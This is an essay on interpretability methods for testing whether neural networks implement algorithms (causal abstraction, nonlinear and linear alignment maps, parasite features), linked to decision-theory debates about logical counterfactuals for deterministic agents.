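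The labels cover only the sequence that actually happened, not what the rock would have done if the program had received a different input. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter theory, in which implementation depends on causes and counterfactuals. As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, a computational state in his theory has several components. Each component must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A pocket calculator meets this requirement, because pressing a different key would have changed the display in the way its program specifies.

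Causal abstraction makes this idea precise by comparing a network and an algorithm under matching interventions. The trick with the rock still works, though, unless we also restrict the alignment map.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the map to apply any invertible function to a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

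1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could in principle list them one by one. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
4. The network has a neuron for every variable of the algorithm, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
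5. Without edits, the network gives the algorithm's answer on every input.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values recorded from runs, including runs that a researcher has already patched. Its conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but apparently seldom does. No condition requires the algorithm's intermediate steps to resemble anything in the network.

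The toy network is small enough to show how the proof works. Take a new algorithm, C, which first checks whether the two input digits are equal. Its intermediate variable M is 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't. It then computes the output from x1 and M:

y = 3·x1 if M = 1
y = x1 + 1 if M = 0

This gives the right answer on all four inputs, although nothing in the network compares the digits. To make C fit anyway, we number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 0 to 3 and describe the activations with two new coordinates, m and k. On unedited runs, both equal the input's number, so input 10 is (2, 2) and input 11 is (3, 3). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can work out M from m.

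Now we patch m from input 11 into the run on 10 and leave k alone, which gives (3, 2). No input produces this pair, so we haven't yet decided which activations it stands for. With M = 1 from input 11 and x1 = 1 from input 10, Algorithm C returns 3. So we let (3, 2) stand for activations that make the network return 3, such as h1 = −1 and h2 = 4. The table shows one way to do this for every patch into the run on 10.

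| Source input | (m, k) after the patch | Algorithm C's answer | Activations we choose (h1, h2) | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 2) | 3 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| 01 | (1, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 10 | (2, 2) | 2 | (1, 1), as in the unedited run | 2 |
| 11 | (3, 2) | 3 | (−1, 4) | 3 |

Infinitely many settings of h1 and h2 lead to each output, so every pair can have its own setting and the map stays invertible. If we do the same for the other three base inputs, algorithm C is right on all 16 interchanges. In a network with more layers, the proof repeats this construction at each layer, and a spare coordinate like k carries forward the record of the input and any earlier patches.

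We did the calculation that C describes ourselves when we chose the activations. We worked out the answer we wanted and then looked for a state that produces it. We could just as easily have fitted an algorithm that returns 0 whenever M has the wrong value for the digits. Both maps have perfect interchange accuracy, but the first implies that the network would have returned 3 on input 10 had it treated the digits as equal, and the second implies that it would have returned 0.

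### Aligning untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map. For the simplest, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best way to group them. The linear map rotated the layer, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). The nonlinear map was a small invertible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers.

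One task, taken from the original DAS study, was hierarchical equality, which compares two pairs of objects. The hypothesis that the network first checks each pair fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones when the maps were linear, but fitted all layers almost perfectly when they were nonlinear. So a claim about which layer holds a variable can depend on how powerful the map is.

In an untrained network with random weights, the most powerful map reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs. But with every kind of map, accuracy for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity stayed near chance (50%), as it had in the original study. Sutter and colleagues found that the activations seem to contain this information, and suspect that their map wasn't powerful enough to use it. A hypothesis can therefore fail because the map is too limited, which makes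 the original failure less reassuring about DAS than it seemed.

The other task was indirect object identification. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task during training. With random weights, all four matched the algorithm perfectly. The two smaller models matched it less well after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become harder for the map to separate.

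These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. The toy example suggests why. When the source and base inputs differ, a patch can create a combination of coordinates that no input produces, and the map can assign that combination to activations that produce the right output, even if the network makes mistakes on unedited inputs. A high interchange accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how well the unedited network performs.

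Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it relies on complete information about the network and its activations. The maps they trained worked on new test examples similar to the training data, but on indirect object identification, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

### Control without explanation

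Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and see its proof as a useful method for controlling a network in terms people understand. Someone with the right map could change the variable for "same shape", leave the other variables alone and get the output that the algorithm predicts. This kind of control is central to causal explanation in Woodward's theory.

Algorithm C shows that such control can explain very little. Setting M gave the predicted output only because we had built the prediction into our map. Anyone who can compute the algorithm's answer could also write it directly into the output. Both procedures control what the network returns without depending on how it normally gets from the input to the answer.

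Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good explanation should also predict what a system does in untested situations. Researchers see only a small sample of a model's behaviour, and most tasks have no exact boundary. The three imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes stand in the same relation as two faces. If the child does this by comparing two judgements of sameness, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows in place of faces too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was too general.

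The toy network can be tested in a similar way, because its equations also accept numbers other than 0 and 1. For x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, it returns 5. Algorithm B predicts 2·2 + 1 = 5. Algorithm C sets M to 0 because the inputs differ, and predicts 2 + 1 = 3. Both algorithms had perfect interchange accuracy on the original inputs, but only B gives the network's output here. B still fails on inputs that activate the ReLU term, which it leaves out.

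An experiment by Huang and colleagues (2025), which Geiger, Harding and Icard cite, provides evidence that this works in language models. Using only linear maps, Huang and colleagues located variables that helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task, including cases where other prediction methods struggled. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two amounts might be given the same question in Turkish lira. Roughly, the model succeeds if it applies the procedure it already has to the new input.

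Geiger, Harding and Icard are also somewhat reassured that arbitrary maps are hard to find. They write that Sutter and colleagues couldn't extract them from networks with several layers. That claim fits the results for the hypothesis about the first object's identity, but not the near-perfect results for the other hypotheses or for the Pythia models.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Allowing only linear maps, as most researchers do in practice, only partly solves the problem. No linear map gives algorithm C a perfect score on the toy network, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use.

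The paper starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The model has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. We add one neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. We then patch along a direction halfway between the neuron's direction and the one that controls number.

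Suppose the verb direction has the value −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", and the model writes "are" when this value is positive. The source and base then differ by 2 in the gender neuron and by 0 in the verb direction. Patching along the halfway direction adds half of the gender difference to each, raising both by 1. The verb direction's value rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". It looks as though the model has a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

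Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction. Activations along the first separate inputs by some property, and moving activations along the second changes the output predictably. The two directions must be causally independent in the model, so that only the map connects them. This independence has no precise definition, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest that it generally holds if the two directions concern unrelated properties, such as gender and verb number, and moving along one doesn't change how the other affects the output.

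The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described work in a similar way, but their second direction is constant on natural inputs. In a parasite feature, both directions can vary in ordinary runs, and the model may use each of them. The model may even often reach the edited state from other prompts, in which case a test for activations outside their normal range could fail to detect the problem.

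A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference it copies. If the verb direction had started at −3 in the example, a rise of 1 would not have been enough. Other invertible linear maps can read the difference in gender and add, say, four times that difference to the verb direction. This also amplifies small differences between two masculine subjects, which shouldn't affect the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists if

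(smallest distance to a threshold) / (largest difference within a group) > (largest distance to cross) / (smallest difference between groups)

The numerator contains distances along the steering direction, and the denominator contains differences along the discriminative direction. The condition holds when the two groups are compact and far apart. The paper gives a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The printed proof of that result subtracts one direction from the other, which moves the output the wrong way. Adding the directions instead fixes the proof.

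### Verbs and sums

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the layer, stretches or compresses two of the new coordinates, and patches one of them. In Pythia-1B, this map was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. A rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect there, but in GPT-2 Medium it did as well as the more flexible map and, at its best, raised the odds of the intended verb form about thirteenfold. Standard DAS may therefore find parasite features too.

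The agreement experiment wouldn't fool a careful researcher. The supposed algorithm predicts "are" after "the woman", but the unedited model prefers "is", so the algorithm fails even without an intervention. A hypothesis about addition is more troublesome, because the model gets the sums right and the hypothesis is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they add the last digits, carry one, and get 91. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for the carried one, copying its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer to 81.

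Rotations had failed to find such a variable. The more flexible map found one that passed this test on new sums, but several results suggest that the variable is parasitic. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved prompts to different points in the plane of the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed with movement along the other. In the same analysis of ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each prompt already lay in the region that produces its own answer.

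They also removed the plane altogether, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. This suggests that the model hardly needs the plane for addition, although later layers might have compensated for the loss.

The same kind of map also worked for deliberately absurd hypotheses. It could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6% each time. If the method confirms these hypotheses as readily as the sensible one, its success with the sensible one is weak evidence that the model has a variable for the carried one. The model may still have such a variable, perhaps in a nonlinear form, but this experiment didn't find it.

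### More than one correct answer

Even without spurious maps, a network can match several algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, found that different algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. The toy network shows the first result if we delete its ReLU term, leaving y = h1 + h2. Algorithm A, which adds x1 to the count of ones, is then right on all 16 interchanges with h2, and Algorithm B is right on all 16 with h2 − h1.

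We needn't choose between A and B here, because A's variable Q is the sum of B's variables P and R, so the two algorithms describe the same calculation in different terms. They imply different effects of changing P only because they hold different variables fixed. The two versions of algorithm C are a more serious case, because they imply different effects of changing M even when the same inputs stay fixed.

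Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask how far one can change a network's coordinates without breaking an existing match. They assume that the activations come in blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. They prove that every such match survives if we change coordinates only within blocks, in any invertible way, and then rearrange them while keeping track of which block each belongs to. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one possible match, though it may leave a particular one intact.

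Changing coordinates from h1 and h2 to p = h1 and r = h2 − h1 mixes two blocks. Q corresponds to h2 alone in the old coordinates but to p + r in the new ones. Setting Q to a constant c now means setting r to c − p, which depends on the current value of p. The intervention has the same effect as before, but it no longer replaces one component with a constant.

If a concept occupies a block of ten activations, this theorem lets researchers edit the whole block without knowing what each activation means. In a small test on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues planned edits in one autoencoder and transferred them to four others trained separately, with errors of about 1%. They had discarded six more autoencoders that reconstructed the data poorly. But the theorem assumes that the blocks and their meanings are known, and researchers are still trying to discover them in language models.

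Another approach is to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) create variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, neither similarity should be consistently higher.

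They tested this on 600 small transformers, each built to use one of six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that sort the list in different ways had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count duplicates. The comparison still requires knowing which components matter. It also measures similarity by how well a linear function converts one network's activations into the other's, so the question of which maps to allow remains.

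### Which maps to allow

The best argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use the information these maps identify. A layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read any single direction without extra work. Linear maps were also more informative in the Pythia experiment. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn indirect object identification after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly along with the model's, whereas the most powerful nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start, so its accuracy gave no indication of what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally.

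Requiring linearity may also exclude genuine variables. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A researcher who allows only straight directions could miss how a model uses such shapes. Linear maps can also pick out parasite features, so requiring linearity doesn't guarantee that the variables found are genuine.

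Another option is to prefer simple maps without requiring them to be linear. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property on its own, even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers proposed reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity and checking whether the probe could also learn arbitrary labels. They never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues see the same impasse for alignment maps.

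The check with arbitrary labels is still useful. A researcher can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and to an algorithm that the model surely doesn't use. If either fits as well as the real hypothesis, interchange accuracy can't support that hypothesis. The untrained Pythia models and the absurd versions of addition are such checks, and they uncovered different problems. An untrained network may not reveal a parasite feature, because the feature can depend on directions the model acquired in training.

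Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training data, such as the one that failed on unfamiliar names, but it doesn't reliably expose parasite features. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the topic of a review control whether Llama judged it positive or negative. For instance, patching from a sentence about a breakfast into one about a concert made "negative" more likely, although both sentences were full of praise. The patches multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by about 37 on average, even though the test used different nouns and adjectives from the training set.

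A map can therefore predict the results of new edits without telling us anything about unedited runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard have a harder test in mind, in which the algorithm must predict what the model does on new inputs when nobody intervenes. In the review experiment, the algorithm would wrongly predict that the model judges praise for food as negative. But this test can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers, so it can only complement interventions.

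Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest looking for variables that are native to the system, meaning part of how it works and not just part of our description. An algorithm that uses such variables has a better chance of predicting new behaviour. They don't give a general test for nativeness. Individual neurons are one candidate, since nonlinear functions such as ReLU are applied to each neuron separately. Another is any direction that a later component reads, which would include many combinations of neurons.

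The toy network supports the broader standard. We found r by changing coordinates, but the ReLU already takes −r as its input. The coordinate m, which made algorithm C fit, appears in none of the network's functions.

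## Counterfactuals for agents whose choices are determined

Counterfactuals are harder to evaluate when a program reasons about its own actions than when a researcher patches a network from outside. Suppose a deterministic program can read its own code and must choose between two actions. To choose well, it has to compare what would happen if it took each one. But its code and situation already determine which action it takes, so one of the two actions it considers is one it provably doesn't take.

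Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have worked on this problem for years, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the problem as constructing an environment in which a deterministic part does something it doesn't actually do. A claim about such a case is a logical counterfactual, which is a claim about what would follow if a computation had an output that it provably does not have. For example, 6288 + 1048 is 7336, so a logical counterfactual might begin "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337".

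An agent can't use the standard definition of conditional probability to evaluate an action it is certain it won't take. The probability of a result B given an action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If the agent is certain it won't take A, both numbers are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money, so it should take the $10. The agent A and its universe U are two short programs that can refer to each other's code:

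- U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5.
- A spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

If the search is long enough, A takes the $5, even though we would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. To see why, let S be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

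1. Suppose S is provable. Then A eventually finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
2. In that case U returns 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because A doesn't return 10, and in logic "if p then q" is true whenever p is false.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, and A's proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So S is provable, A finds the proof, and A takes the $5.

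Every step of the proof is valid, and thinking longer doesn't help the agent. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because the agent takes the $5 on the grounds that taking the $10 would get it nothing, which is true only because it takes the $5.

The logician's "if" would be just as useless for a neural network. On input 10, the toy network computes h1 = 1, so the sentence "if h1 is 0 on input 10, the output is 1,000" is true in the logician's sense, as it would be with any other output. Researchers avoid this problem by deleting the equation h1 = x1 before they work out what follows from h1 = 0.

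### Attempts at repair

The agent could search for short proofs first and choose whichever action the first proof favours. In this example, it would quickly prove that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that these don't get much longer as the universe becomes harder to predict.

Another suggestion is that no agent can be completely certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. That makes the probabilities well defined but not sensible. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, a cosmic ray is responsible nearly every time it takes the $100. An agent that judges actions by what they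 are evidence for will therefore expect to lose $900 by taking the $100. So it takes the $1, which preserves the correlation between taking the $100 and being hit by a cosmic ray.

Under epsilon-exploration, the agent occasionally takes each action at moments it can't predict, and learns from the results. This often works, but an action may have different consequences as an unpredictable exception than as a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The agent might get away with a single random theft, but it wouldn't get the job if its policy were to steal.

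According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the equivalent for agents that rely on proofs is the "chicken rule". If the agent proves that it will take one action, it immediately takes a different one. A sound proof system then can't contain such a proof, so the agent can't use one to show that the alternative is worthless.

Another option is to keep the agent's code out of the axioms its proof search may use. According to a comment on the forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, this works by restoring a "cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. That seems right, and the approach is close to a researcher deleting the equation for h1. It also gives up part of the original aim of describing an agent that can reason about itself as it would about anything else.

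Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that keeps its code and changes what it looks for. It starts with the best outcome and searches for an action that provably leads to it, then moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for a way to get $10. It can prove from U's code that returning 10 leads to $10. Could it first find a spurious proof that returning 5 leads to $10? If it did, it would return 5 and get $5, so the sentence it had proved would be false. A sound system has no such proof, and the agent takes the $10. (It does need to know whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can always work out.)

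The method can still fail when we apply it to a different program. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and the environment gives a payoff of 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Since the program provably never returns "Medium", we can prove that if it returned "Medium", the payoff would be 3. The method may then pick "Medium" as the program's best option, depending on the order of the search. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent too. An experimenter wouldn't need to decide, because replacing the program's output with each word in turn gives payoffs of 3, 2 and 1.

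### A dilemma between identical programs

Suppose two copies of a deterministic program play a prisoner's dilemma. They receive the same input, can't communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the first copy's listed first:

| | Copy 2 cooperates | Copy 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Copy 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

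Three decision theories give different rules for calculating the expected payoff V of an action a:

evidential: E(V | act = a)
causal: E(V | do(act = a))
functional: E(V | do(F = a))

In evidential decision theory, an agent treats its action as evidence and works out what else is likely given that evidence. In causal decision theory, the agent uses the do-operator to cut the action off from its causes, then changes only what the action causes. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent intervenes on the output of the mathematical function it computes. This also changes everything else that depends on the function, including what happens when other people or systems compute it.

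Say the code makes both copies defect, and we ask what would have happened if copy 1 had cooperated.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| Causal counterfactual | Cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| Functional counterfactual | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |

On the causal reading, copy 1 would have scored one point less by cooperating. Defecting is also one point better when copy 1 is unsure what copy 2 will do. If copy 2 cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. On the functional reading, cooperating is better because mutual cooperation gives 2 and mutual defection gives 1. The evidential calculation also favours cooperation, but the calculation is undefined if copy 1 is already certain that it will defect.

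The functional answer implies a strange kind of influence. *Can you control the past?*, an essay that accepts it, describes moving another person's arm in another room just by moving your own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare copies of an agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. In their terms, a causal decision theorist intervenes on a token (this particular action), while a functional decision theorist intervenes on the type.

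Both theories require the agent to imagine something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares object that under the causal theory, the agent imagines two identical programs giving different outputs on the same input. A cosmic ray hitting one of the computers could make that happen, but under the functional theory, the agent imagines a function returning a value it doesn't return, which no hardware fault could cause. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback. They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent may have already worked out its own output.

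Another option is to ask what would happen if the agent used a different function, which involves no contradiction. This doesn't save any work, because a twin still runs the old function and a predictor still models it. The agent has to suppose that these copies change too.

The functional theory can't preserve every correlation either. In Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000 and another contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put in the million only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. The functional theory calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, because the predictor's model of the agent depends on the same function as the agent's choice. But if a gene caused both a love of smoking and cancer, the theory would ignore the correlation between smoking and cancer, because refraining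 from smoking wouldn't remove the gene. To distinguish these cases, the agent needs a graph that shows what depends on the function. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent has this graph, and describe how to obtain one as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Many philosophers would reject the theory even if it came with a method for drawing the graph. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a review of the theory, considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Taking both is then guaranteed to yield $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz regards taking both as the rational choice, although people who take one box usually end up richer.

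### Doing without logical counterfactuals

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that a good account of logical counterfactuals is unlikely, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X, believing that it could have taken Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. To keep believing that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A returns Y.

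Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before choosing, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary "if" statements about both actions. Once it knows what it did, the statements about Y become trivially true and useless. A faster computer might know from the start what the robot will do, so two observers can disagree about whether the robot had a real alternative. Spurious proofs also remain a danger, since a robot that becomes certain of its action too early can prove anything about the other actions.

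The second alternative, which Taylor came to prefer, is policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, B, and would have seen B when it looked. This counterfactual is coherent, but it requires the past to have been different too, because the programmers would have had to type different code.

This works like a backtracking counterfactual, although Taylor doesn't compare the two. It keeps the rule that code determines action and changes the conditions that produced the code. It therefore shares the weakness that many different pasts could have led to the other action. Suppose the robot has learned over a lifetime that turning left pays $10 and turning right pays $5. A world in which its programming makes it turn right might be very unusual, perhaps one where turning right pays $100. The robot might then turn right because of facts that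 don't hold in the actual world. Taylor replies that it is stranger still to imagine the same payoff-maximising code turning right when left obviously pays more.

Agents can sometimes cooperate without supposing anything false about their own output. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, it is provable that a proof of cooperation would make both copies cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both cooperate. The theorem that leads the other agent to take the $5 gives a good result here. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could gain by defecting.

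### Free choice and the laws of nature

For humans, the laws of nature and the distant past take the place of source code and input. Lewis's 1981 essay *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* defends the view that we can act freely even if the world is deterministic. In his example, he left his hand on his desk. On his small-miracles account, described earlier, a law would have been broken if he had raised it. Does it follow that he was able to break a law?

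Lewis accepts the weak claim that he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken. He rejects the strong claim that he was able to break a law, meaning that his act would itself have violated a law or caused a violation. If he had raised his hand, the miracle would have come shortly before, so raising it wouldn't have caused the miracle. If he could throw a stone faster than light, he would be able to break a law.

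That is a defence of free action, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed has shown that the same counterfactuals cause trouble when used to guide choices. In *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010), Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the laws of nature together determine that she will now take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
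|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie is a determinist and can't affect the distant past. Whether P is true or false, Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1, because P is then false, and certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2, because P is then true.

Ahmed argues that causal decision theory can't leave the two impossible outcomes, winning $10 and losing $10, out of the table, because it requires considering what would happen if Suzie acted otherwise while the past stayed as it was. Rejecting determinism doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the laws only make it 80% likely that the past state matches her choice, and the payoffs are now $3 and −$1 for Bet 1, and $1 and −$3 for Bet 2. Bet 1 is still better by $2 in each column, but on average it loses 20 cents while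 Bet 2 gains 20 cents.

A related case concerns the laws themselves. You are confident, but not certain, that a deterministic theory L is true, and you want to say something true about it. Obviously you should affirm L. Now apply Lewis's counterfactuals, assuming first that L is true:

| | You will in fact affirm L | You will in fact deny L |
|---|---|---|
| If you affirmed L | You would be right | L would be false, so you would be wrong |
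| If you denied L | L would be false, so you would be right | You would be wrong |

In each column, the two options do equally well. So if L is true, the theory gives you no reason to affirm it. If L is false, you do better by denying it. *Decision-making under determinism*, a post on Schwarz's blog, explains that your remaining doubt about L then makes denying it the better option, so you end up asserting something you think is false.

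In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no theory of counterfactuals can give causal decision theorists the right verdict in both of two problems. The proof covers any decision theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that you choose it. In the first problem, raising your hand affirms a deterministic theory D. In the second, you mainly want H to be true, where H is the claim that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand, but you would also slightly prefer to keep your hand down. A causal decision theorist should raise the hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second.

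Let a be the probability that H and D are both true, supposing you raise your hand, and b the probability that H is true and D false. Supposing you keep it down, H and D can't both be true. Let d be the probability that H is true and D false in that case, and f the probability that both are false. The first verdict requires a > d + f, since affirming D must be more likely to be right than denying it. The second requires a + b ≤ d if it is to hold however much you care about H. Together they imply that a is both greater than d and no greater than d, which is impossible.

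Elga surveys several ways out. One could let the past depend on the choice, as Dorr and Loewer do, exclude combinations of past and action that the laws forbid, or deny that these are genuine decisions. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, traces the trouble to the classic version of the theory, which relies on counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard account of counterfactuals and suggest either adding impossible worlds or describing the decision with terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world. Gallow (2022), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, develops an account in which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. Despite these replies, a theory that values options in the way Elga describes still has to give up one of the two verdicts.

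### The experimenter and the agent

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the five-and-ten problem looks so easy to us because we stand outside it and have defined the universe as a function with a gap where the agent goes. We can put one agent in the gap, then another, and compare the results. They point out that most of the work of constructing these counterfactuals is in dividing the universe this way, and that the agent can't simply observe the division from inside.

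They are writing about decision problems and don't discuss activation patching, but an interpretability researcher is in much the same position as someone analyzing the agent in the five-and-ten problem from outside. Setting h1 to 0 on input 10 produces a different program, so its output of 1 doesn't contradict the original program's output of 2. But a deliberating agent that uses logical counterfactuals supposes that the original program, unchanged, returns something else, which contradicts what running it would show.

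The same difference explains why Ahmed's bets don't carry over to patching. Let P be the claim that the prompt and the unedited weights make h1 equal 1. P stays true when the researcher overwrites h1 with 0, because the edit comes from outside the system that P describes. Suzie can't act from outside the system in her bet, because the past and the laws it describes determine everything about her, including her decision.

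The result of an experiment doesn't depend on how the researcher came to choose the edit. The researcher is also a physical system whose choice is determined, and the puzzle would return if they had to bet on whether the laws of nature determine that choice. But "With h1 set to 0, this network returns 1 on input 10" is true whether or not anyone was free to run the experiment. Interpretability researchers can therefore leave the dispute between causal and functional decision theory unresolved, as long as they specify the program they ran.

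### Beliefs and copies

Counterfactual claims about a model's beliefs often don't specify what to change. For example, a researcher could test the claim "if the model had believed that the Colosseum is in Paris, it would have recommended a French phrase book" by patching the activation at the word "Colosseum", changing the weights that supply the city, adding a false sentence to the prompt, or training the model on altered texts. Each method produces a definite result, but the results may differ. A patch at one layer might change the model's answer about which city the Colosseum is in but not its answer about which language people speak there.

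If we refuse to choose, and suppose that the same weights on the same prompt produce a different belief, we are back with the agent's contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic are supposed to fail when an algorithm returns something it doesn't return, and what else would change as a result. They don't raise the question for beliefs in a neural network, but it seems to apply there unchanged, and we would have to ask which of the model's other activations would also differ.

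A second ambiguity arises when a program does the same calculation more than once. We can write the two prisoners as a single program, in which g is the decision function and s is the shared input:

a = g(s)
b = g(s)
y = copy 1's payoff for the actions a and b

If g returns "defect", y is 1. Overwriting a with "cooperate" changes y to 0, which is the causal answer. Replacing g itself with a function that returns "cooperate" changes y to 2, which is the functional answer. Both are ordinary edits, and neither involves a contradiction, because each one changes the program.

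Transformers offer the same choice, since they use the same weights at every position in a text. Patching a neuron at one position is like overwriting a. Changing the weights that feed the neuron is like replacing g, and affects every position in every run that uses those weights. Suppose a researcher wants to know what would have happened if a model had not classified a request as harmful. If the model makes that classification again at each new token, an edit at a single token may have little effect. This would show only that changing one instance of the classification isn't enough, not that the classification doesn't matter.

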